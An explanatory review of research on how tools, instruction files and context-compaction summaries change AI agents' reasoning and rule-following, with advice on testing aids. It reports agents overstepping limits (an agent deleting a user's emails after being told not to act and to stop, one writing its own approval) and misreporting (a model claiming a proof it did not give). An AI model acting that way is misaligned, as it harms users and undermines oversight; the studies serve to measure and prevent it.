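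*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) calls this problem "tool-induced myopia". The code runs correctly, unlike the corrupted code tools in earlier experiments, but the model narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. Using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument doesn't count as myopia.

To study it, the researchers collected competition problems and had GPT-5 select those for which Python code would help but not suffice, which left 1,679. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter.

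### A search presented as a proof

One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Six numbers can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, and any of the three products can be the total, so there are 45 possible equations for each smallest number n.

Gemini 2.5 Flash started with algebra, using the largest possible product, (n + 4)(n + 5), as the total. It found one solution, n = 6, which gives 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script that tried all 15 pairings for each n up to a limit. The script found two more sets, starting at 1 and 2. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its final answer.

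The answer is right, and the code improved it, since the algebra had found only one of the three sets. But the search can't rule out solutions beyond its limit. That takes one more step. The two products being added come to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution therefore requires:

*2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20*

This simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, which is false for every n above 6. A computer check of n from 1 to 6 then completes the proof. Without the bound on n, the same check would only support a guess.

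In another example, o4-mini gave a correct answer but not the argument it claimed to have. It had to find the most cells a chess piece can visit without repeats on a 7 × 7 board, if the piece can move to any neighbouring cell except one in the same column. The model answered 43, said that a "sharper" counting argument proved this, and mentioned a computer search as one way to find a path that long. The proof is short. Every move switches between odd- and even-numbered columns. The even columns have 21 cells, so the piece can visit at most 22 cells in the odd columns, or 43 in total.

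### How the researchers scored reasoning

Final answers can't reveal these gaps, so Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also scored the reasoning behind correct answers in three ways. First, GPT-5 rated each model's two solutions, shown in random order, for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation, and picked the one with fewer. Second, GPT-5 counted the steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacked, although this can penalise a valid alternative method. Third, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps judged whether each step was sound.

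| Model | Right answers: no code | With code | Comparisons won: no code | With code | Reference steps missing: no code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
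| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 52.8% |

The largest gain in accuracy with code was 19.3 points, for o4-mini. The paper also reports that models without code won comparisons of reasoning "up to 41.5% more often". This relative figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of comparisons without code and 41.4% with it, a gap of 17.2 points. Its accuracy fell slightly with code. The two models that gained the most accuracy, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, won more comparisons with code than without, so the study doesn't show that larger gains in accuracy came with larger losses in reasoning.

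The other measures are more consistent. With code, all seven models left out more of the reference steps, and six had lower scores for sound steps. This may be partly because code let the models solve harder problems, where a complete argument is more difficult to write. But errors of logic also became more common in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, when the comparison was limited to problems that a model solved both with and without code.

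It is less clear that the code's output caused the decline. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. Suppose the versions with and without the interpreter were equally good on the rest. Even if the version without it had won every comparison in which the other ran code, it would have won 58.2% overall, slightly less than it did. So unless code use was more common among the problems in the comparison, something else must have contributed. Perhaps having the interpreter changed how the model reasoned, as an unnecessary weather tool changed what models would answer in the study by Paturi and colleagues.

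The researchers also inspected 70 solutions by hand, choosing ones that had correct answers but scored poorly on all three measures of reasoning. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them, but because of how the solutions were chosen, this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary solutions.

These results mainly show worse reasoning behind correct answers. The study didn't measure stated confidence, and in experiments by Xuan and colleagues, a code interpreter made a small model less confident in its mistakes. Still, a reader who accepts the chess solution because it mentions a proof has been misled about how well the model supported its answer.

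How much this matters depends on the task. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested newer models on 329 combinatorial problems with answers that a program can verify. Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5%, and 60% of its code calls used brute-force loops, which try possibilities one by one. A search that finds a valid answer is enough when the task is to find an arrangement that meets certain conditions, but it is not enough when the question covers infinitely many cases or the user needs to know why the answer is true.

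### Training a model to finish the argument

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its results only as "helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The second was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions using the new instruction, then created the rejected versions by rewriting passages to rely on the code's output and skip steps. Both solutions in each pair had the right answer, so the training targeted only the reasoning.

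| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Comparisons won | Reference steps missing | Score for sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 24.6% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| Code | 27.0% | 45.6% | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| Code with instruction | 25.1% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| Code after training | 27.6% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The instruction improved the comparisons but removed most of the accuracy that code had added. Training kept that accuracy and did better on two of the three measures of reasoning. Its extra 0.6 points of accuracy amount to six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

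However, the score for sound steps fell with both remedies. The researchers had also told GPT-4.1 to use phrases such as "the computation suggests" in the rewritten passages. The trained model may therefore have learned, in part, to avoid these phrases, which could make a solution look better to a judge without making it more complete.

### Separating a tool's format from its results

A tool adds both its results and instructions for calling it to a model's input, and the model has to divide its work into calls and replies. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these effects separately. They call the harm from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax".

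Three models each solved school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, some with distracting text added, in four ways: with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with a prompt in the format used for tools but no tool, with a calculator that returned nothing useful, and with a working calculator.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Tool format only | Calls with no useful result | Working calculator |
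|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between neighbouring columns add up to the total effect of the tool:

*total change = effect of format + effect of calling procedure + effect of real results*

For GPT-4.1-mini, the total is −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points. The real results added 27.8 points, which was less than the 41.9 points lost from the other two terms.

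The last two parts of this sum are hard to interpret. When a model requests a calculation and gets no result, its tool is broken, so the 37.9 points include the harm from that failure. Part of the 27.8-point gain therefore comes from repairing the tool. Neither the effect of format nor the total has this problem.

The calculator induced many errors. The published percentages imply that, with the calculator, GPT-4.1-mini got about 408 (18%) of the 2,268 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and corrected only about 55 wrong answers. Qwen3-4B lost about 951 of its 2,136 correct answers (45%) and corrected about 117 wrong ones. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these changes, but it can't explain such large net losses. Zhang and colleagues didn't record the models' confidence, so we don't know whether the wrong answers were confident.

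The distracting text wasn't the main cause, since the calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 17.8 points on the original problems, more than its average loss. The most common failure was stopping after too few calculations. The calculator also had little to add, because each model could use ordinary reasoning to solve 90% to 95% of the problems that it solved with real results but not with useless ones.

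Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to detect when a model was about to answer too early and make it take another step. In a separate test of Qwen3-4B with a calculator, the program raised accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a step in which the model criticised its own work raised it to 74.9%. The same model scored 82.6% without any tool, so removing the calculator worked better for these problems. A developer would discover this only by measuring the model's accuracy without tools.

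That advice doesn't apply to every tool or task. On questions that require several facts, the same three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points with tools. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a working code tool brought newer models close to 100% on arithmetic that they often got wrong without it.

### Instruction files for coding agents

An instruction file also gives an agent extra things to do. Developers often put one, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The file may describe the project's layout, explain how to run its tests, or require certain tools. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such files, and many coding agents can generate one.

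In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help. They built 138 tasks from real changes to 12 Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each task described a fault or a missing feature, and the agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. The agents attempted each task with no instruction file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file.

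| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| **Average** | **59.6%** | **57.8%** | **62.0%** |

Generated files lowered the average success rate by about 2 points, and developers' files raised it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant. On a second set of tasks from more popular repositories, the average success rate was 48.3% with generated files and 48.8% without a file.

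Reports of the study often claim clearer harm than these figures support. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that the files "generally reduce" success rates, and InfoQ (2026) reported that they "may often hinder" agents. In the current version of the paper, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude only that the files don't generally improve success.

The rise in cost is much better established. The files increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. Developers' files added less, at most 19% for any agent, and an average of 3.34 extra steps per task. So for most users, the harm would be a larger bill. The study doesn't show that the files made agents confidently wrong.

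### Why the files cost more

The agents followed the instruction files closely. They used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning, depending on the instruction file and the set of tasks.

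To find out which instructions raised the cost, Gloaguen and colleagues removed one kind at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the testing instructions, the average cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, and the agent solved 92 of the 138 tasks instead of 94. On the second set of tasks, the cost also fell and the success rate rose slightly. Neither change in success was statistically significant, so the testing instructions had raised the cost with no clear benefit.

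Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. Their evidence supports the claim that these requirements add work, but not that they make failure more likely. Some of the extra tests may also have been useful, since they could have caught faults that the study's own tests didn't cover. The researchers didn't measure the security or efficiency of the finished code.

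Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although its input already contained the text. The descriptions added little partly because the repositories already had other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, generated files improved success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files. A file that only adds expense in a well-documented project may therefore be useful in one with no documentation.

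### Shorter running times

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to have found the opposite. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the developers' instruction file. With the file, the median running time fell 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the agent wrote fell 16.58%.

These figures measure speed and the length of the output. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked, although they inspected 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent can finish sooner because it learned from the file where to look or because it skipped something necessary, and we can't tell which from the running time alone. The median total of text that the agent read and wrote rose by about 1%, so shorter runs didn't necessarily cost less.

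The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and selected instruction files that covered the project's purpose, structure and coding conventions. These choices may have favoured files that save an agent time.

A later experiment suggests that the effect on time depends on what the file asks for. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two newer agents on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without the project's instructions and 25 of 45 with them, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without them and 29 of 51 with them. Khatri estimates that an experiment with so few tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

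The instruction file in one repository included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt dropped from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But the result is consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents tend to follow their instruction files. An agent that does so will spend more time if the file requires extra tests, and less if it lists tests to avoid.

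## Summaries used in place of the source

On long tasks, agents often work from summaries. Some documents are too long to read in full, and an agent's record of messages, files and tool results can outgrow its model's input limit. When that happens, many agents replace the record with a summary, which developers call compaction. An agent can follow only the instructions in its input, so it will miss any that the summary leaves out.

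Suppose a patient's record contains this note: "Took ibuprofen for three days in May 2024 without problems. May now have a stomach ulcer. No ibuprofen until the endoscopy result is back." A summary reads: "Has taken ibuprofen without problems." This is true, but it omits the date, the length of the treatment, the possible ulcer and the prohibition. An agent that relies on the summary to choose a painkiller might well pick ibuprofen, which could make an ulcer bleed.

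When Yang and colleagues planted a false claim in a sub-agent's report, an agent with access to the document could have found the error. The ibuprofen summary contains no false claim to find, and nothing in it shows that anything is missing. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for handling long agent histories, expresses the problem like this:

*C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂*

H₁ and H₂ are two different histories, and C is the process that shortens them. A patient with a healthy stomach could have the same summary as the patient with the suspected ulcer. However carefully the agent reasons, it can't tell from the summary which patient it has. The summary may also leave out what the next request needs because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the program that writes it must choose what to keep before that request arrives.

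### Scientific findings without their limits

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first describes a whole category instead of the people studied, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second uses the present tense, which extends a result beyond the original sample. The third recommends an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original had none.

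The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

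Telling these models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse for all of them except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also compared models with the experts who summarise articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 articles were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would have, which is less than three times as many. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so they might not do as well against the models as these experts did.

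Some of the changes are harmless. For the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense, so the main measure may mostly reflect changes of tense. Other changes could affect treatment. One study found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and the time limit, and it added the claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

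The study compared texts, so it can't show how often a doctor or an agent would make a worse decision after reading a summary. It also didn't test any models newer than March 2025. Among those it did test, newer models weren't reliably better. Given the same 100 abstracts, LLaMA 2 produced 51 summaries with broad conclusions and LLaMA 3.3 produced 89.

### Which instructions survive compaction

A coding agent can recover many lost details by rereading its files, but not a rule that exists only in the conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this on tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The agents had to follow three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

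The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that disappears usually stays lost. Some of the rise may also reflect which models wrote the later summaries, since the two GPT models lost the most rules and could compact 15 to 28 times in a run. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

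A developer who looked only at test scores could miss this. Making Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compact earlier, and therefore more often, hardly affected their scores.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Perhaps models keep the information required to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions.

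In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They inserted rules such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" into long records of chats, tool use and research, then had several programs shorten the records. On average, the shortened versions kept 17% of the rules.

The conditions were harsher than in the real coding sessions. Most of the compactors used small open models, and two didn't write summaries. In the chat test, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations and put the rule at the start, so a summariser could easily have treated it as an old, irrelevant remark. But even with 126 existing constraints from software projects, no compactor kept more than 28.6%. The rate of loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the record.

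A rule's position also affected whether it was kept. In the tool-use records, one of the better compactors kept 80% of the rules in the user's last message, 57% of those in the middle and 36% of those at the start, where people often state them. Labelling a rule as important helped, but with the same compactor it raised the share kept only from 24.4% to 38.3%.

### What agents do after losing a rule

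Losing a rule causes harm only if the agent then breaks it. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with seven models and nine tasks. For example, an agent might learn that it must not email anyone outside the company, do some unrelated work, and then receive a request to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

Agents with the full history never broke a rule, but after one compaction replaced that history with a summary, they broke the rules in 30% of attempts. Chen had three models check 81 of the summaries, and they judged 18 to still contain the rule. None of those 18 led to a violation. The other 63 led to violations in 40% of cases, not far from the 47% among agents that had never received the rule.

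Chen ran a further test to separate the effect of losing the rule from the other effects of a long or shortened history. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with a long, uncompacted history. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never did when Chen put the rule back into that summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern. Agents never exceeded their authority with the full history or with a summary that kept the limits, but they exceeded it in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the limits. The 87% comes from four "high-yield" areas of work, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

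Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. The table shows how often they broke a rule, with 15 attempts for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the summariser and the agent. Chen concludes that they depend on the summariser alone, but DeepSeek broke the rule far more often than Claude did when both used DeepSeek's summaries. A developer who changes only the model that writes the summaries would still need to retest the whole system.

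Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules that a model couldn't infer, such as a company's spending limit, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database. Models often follow the general rules even without being told to, so a test that covered only those rules would miss most of the harm.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which probably raised the overall violation rate. When the word limit increased from 15 to 300, the rate fell from 28% to 7%. Lost rules also don't explain every violation. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction.

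### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, had deleted emails from her inbox. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshots show it running deletion commands while she told it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end the process.

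Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), she had already tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks. She called relying on that experience a "rookie mistake". If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, no amount of testing on it could have revealed this fault.

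The screenshots support her account of the deletions but don't show what the summary contained, so her explanation is plausible but remains her own diagnosis. She also told another user that she had earlier removed instructions for the agent to "be proactive" and might have missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The loss of her first instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after she sent new instructions to stop.

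Accounts also differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman reported that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete her emails. One command in the screenshots targeted all emails older than 15 February except those on a list to keep.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails and an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued five times from each of 20 compacted histories, with messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

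The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 continuations, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had left the instruction out (37%). The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but it can't confirm what happened to Yue's agent. The percentages are rough because the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries.

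When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions fell to 13 in 100. One agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. At least one summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so restoring the missing rule may not undo all of a summary's changes.

### Remedies and their costs

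The most direct way to protect a rule is to keep it outside the text that the agent summarises. Chen's system stored each rule separately and added its exact words back every time the agent summarised its history. This eliminated violations in the main experiment and added only about 47 tokens (word fragments) to the input. The agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted tasks, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history, so they did not become too cautious.

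This requires a person or program to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of record, and building it took at most about 13 seconds for a record of 100,000 tokens. The capture rate was lowest, at 88%, for rules about what the agent may do, which include instructions to wait for approval, where a mistake may be hardest to undo.

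A simpler program can search for sentences that resemble rules and put them back after the text is shortened. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), one method of shortening text kept 2% to 55% of rules, depending on the setting, and restoring rules this way raised the range to 60% to 83%. The list that Wang and colleagues describe only grows, so a developer would need a way to delete rules that the user has withdrawn. An instruction file that the agent reloads after compaction would also keep withdrawn rules if nobody updated it.

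Compacting earlier can help a summary keep more rules. When Wang and colleagues halved the length of the tool-use records, the compactor that had kept 36% of the rules at the start now kept 59%. But an agent that compacts earlier must do so more often, and each new summary may drop a rule.

A link to the full source lets an agent recover details missing from a summary, but only if the agent opens it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary. This did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although the test covered only three papers. They didn't report whether the link helped agents follow their rules. An agent that doesn't notice anything missing from its summary has little reason to open the link, so a link is probably more useful if the system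 requires the agent to open it at certain points.

The best time to require rereading the source is before an action that the agent can't undo. Rereading the entire history before every deletion would cancel much of the saving from compaction, and the history may no longer fit in the model's input. Rereading only the user's messages takes much less computation and would have recovered the instruction in the inbox experiment. For a claim from a document, the agent could reread the passage that supports it, including who the researchers studied and for how long. This takes little work for one prescription but a lot for a review of a thousand papers.

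Rereading still relies on the agent to obey what it finds. A deletion tool that refuses to run until the user approves a list would work even if the summary had lost the instruction. Wang and colleagues' tool had no such check. Such a check interrupts the user, though, and a person who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading.

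## How to test an aid before deployment

A useful test includes the conditions in which an aid fails. Summer Yue's test inbox, for example, may have been too small to trigger the compaction she later blamed for the deleted emails. A useful test also runs the agent without the aid, as a baseline.

### Name the decision and measure the agent alone

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants an agent to approve prescriptions or hold them for a pharmacist. Simple rules already handle the easy cases, so the agent gets the difficult ones, such as patients whose records contain vague or contradictory allergy entries. A separate program reads each record and writes the agent a one-line note. The agent can also open the record.

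The note affects the choice between approving a prescription and holding it. The most harmful mistake is to approve a drug that causes a severe allergic reaction. Holding a safe prescription delays treatment and takes up a pharmacist's time, but it usually does much less harm.

These stakes determine which tasks to test. If 2% of the prescriptions conflict with a serious allergy, a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten chances to make the worst mistake. The developer should add many more such cases and score them separately, then multiply the error rate on those cases by 2% to estimate how often the mistake will happen in practice. Setting an acceptable rate before the test also helps, because people who have seen the results are tempted to choose a limit that the results already meet.

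The agent should then attempt every task several times without the note. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests three times, and a developer could use their rule that an agent can do a task alone if it succeeds in at least two of three tries. Sometimes these runs are enough to decide whether to use the note. If the agent is right 99% of the time from the record alone, the note can add very little but can still do harm. For a robot policy trained with marks, the unaided runs should include some with the marks switched off.

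### Run the same tasks with different notes

The next step is to repeat the tasks and change only the note. In this table, the prescription is for penicillin, and the patient is allergic to it in every row except the last.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Compare with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Only the record | A second run without the note | Random variation |
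| Blank aid | "Allergy note unavailable." | No aid | The effect of the note's format |
| True and relevant | "Tests confirmed a penicillin allergy." | No aid | The benefit of a good note |
| True but irrelevant | "Flu vaccine given in October." | Blank aid | Distraction |
| Incomplete | "Latex allergy." | No aid, and the true and relevant note | Whether the agent treats an omission as reassurance |
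| False assurance | "Tests ruled out a penicillin allergy." | No aid, and the true and relevant note | Whether the agent approves a dangerous drug |
| False alarm | "Tests confirmed a penicillin allergy." | No aid, and a true note that there is no allergy | Whether the agent holds a safe drug |

The developer should compare each false note with a true one about the same allergy, as Liu and Gao did with code, to measure the effect of the note being false. Comparing it with no note shows whether the agent does better without help. The developer should keep the results for assurances and alarms separate, since the two effects can cancel out in an average.

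A blank note should say only that no information is available. "No allergies found" would be a false assurance for this patient.

Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, tools, step limit and model version. Mixing the conditions is also better than finishing one before starting the next, because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. A developer who ran all the unaided tasks in March and all the aided ones in April could mistake an update for an effect of the note.

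For each run, the developer should save the answer, the agent's stated confidence, the checks it made and any conflict it reported to the user. The record of checks shows whether the agent opened the patient's file or just repeated the note. When the answer is wrong both with and without the note, higher confidence with the note can still reveal harm.

Testers should count a conflict as reported only when the agent states it explicitly, as in "The note says there is no allergy, but the record lists one." Hedging isn't enough. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, runs in which Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words after its first search were more likely to fail, so hedging didn't mean that the model was resisting bad evidence.

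Someone should also check a sample of these records by hand. Liu and Gao used a program that searched answers for phrases disputing a note. Its flags were almost always right, but it missed 24% to 30% of the disputes that two language models found. A developer who relied on such a program would underestimate how often the agent challenged its notes.

### Where to find realistic wrong notes

The best errors to test with are ones the program has already made. The pharmacy could have pharmacists check a random sample of old notes against the records, which would provide realistic errors and an estimate of how often the program is wrong. Complaints alone would give a biased sample, because people report the errors they notice, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody noticed.

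Old data can also supply wrong annotations for tests. Running the program on last year's copy of a record, from before the patient's reaction to penicillin, produces a note that was once correct but is now out of date. Near-miss values make good tests too, such as an allergy from the file of a patient with a similar name or a dose from the next row of a table. A robot or an image model can be tested with a mask or box drawn neatly around the wrong object.

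The program normally writes only one note for each record, either true or false, so testers can't use its logged errors to compare a true and a false note on the same record. Invented errors make that comparison possible but may be easier to detect than real ones. A good test therefore uses invented errors for controlled comparisons and logged errors to check that the results apply to the real program.

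The developer should prepare each wrong note once and reuse it in every run. Yang and colleagues gave each search question a fixed wrong answer and stored the altered summaries, so that variation in the planted errors could not explain differences between runs. They also read every summary to confirm that the original was accurate and the altered version contained the intended mistake. This check matters when a language model writes the wrong notes, because the model may leave the correct value elsewhere in the text or add a second error.

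### Separate induced errors from chance

Consider again the invented agent that got 700 of 1,000 tasks right alone. With an aid, it repaired 130 tasks and broke 50. McNemar's test shows whether a difference like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 820 tasks that had the same result both times and uses only the 180 that changed:

*McNemar statistic = (repaired − broken)² ÷ (repaired + broken) = 80² ÷ 180 = 35.6*

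If the aid had no effect, repairs and breaks would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. A value of 35.6 would occur less than once in 100 million tests, so the improvement in the average is almost certainly real.

When results change on only a few tasks, an exact version of the test is better. With false assurances, one of Liu and Gao's models changed ten verdicts from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If each of those 11 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 1.2% of the time (24 in 2,048).

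McNemar's test only compares the number of repaired tasks with the number of broken ones, so it can't show whether the 50 broken tasks are real induced errors. An aid that repaired 100 tasks and broke 100 would score zero, as if it had done nothing.

The agent might fail some of the 50 tasks on a second try without the aid, because a language model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Testing the aid only on tasks the agent passed the first time makes this variation look like harm. Suppose an agent guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right. If it guesses again on those 50 with a useless note, it will get about 25 wrong, and the note will appear to have caused these errors.

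Liu and Gao encountered this problem when they considered whether models follow notes that agree with their usual tendency to flag or clear code. They rejected the idea because changes to the prompt unrelated to its content reversed verdicts about as often.

Comparing the aided run with a second unaided run shows roughly how many of the changes are due to chance. Suppose the second run gets 30 of the original 700 tasks wrong. About 30 of the 50 broken tasks would then be due to chance, and the aid would have caused the other 20 or so, or 2.9% of the 700. If the second run also gets 30 of the other 300 tasks right, the aid is responsible for about 100 repairs instead of 130. The net gain is still 80, because the 30 random changes in each direction cancel out.

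The estimate of 20 could be due to chance, so the developer should compare the two later runs task by task. Suppose 15 of the 700 tasks fail in both the second unaided run and the aided run. That leaves 35 that fail only with the aid and 15 that fail only without it. McNemar's test gives (35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than 1% of the time.

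These totals still don't show which tasks the agent failed because of the aid. The developer could run the 50 suspects ten more times with the aid and ten more without it, and judge them only on the new runs. A task that succeeds nine times without the aid and once with it shows a clear induced error, while one that succeeds six times without the aid and five times with it is just difficult.

### What a test with no induced errors proves

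Suppose the agent gets 300 tasks right alone and gets them all right again with the aid. The true rate of induced errors may still be above zero. If that rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent tasks is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. If the aid caused errors on 1% of such tasks, a test of this size would miss the problem about one time in 20.

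Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives the approximate bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks. Only tasks that the agent can do without the aid count, so an agent with 70% accuracy needs about 430 tasks to get 300 that count.

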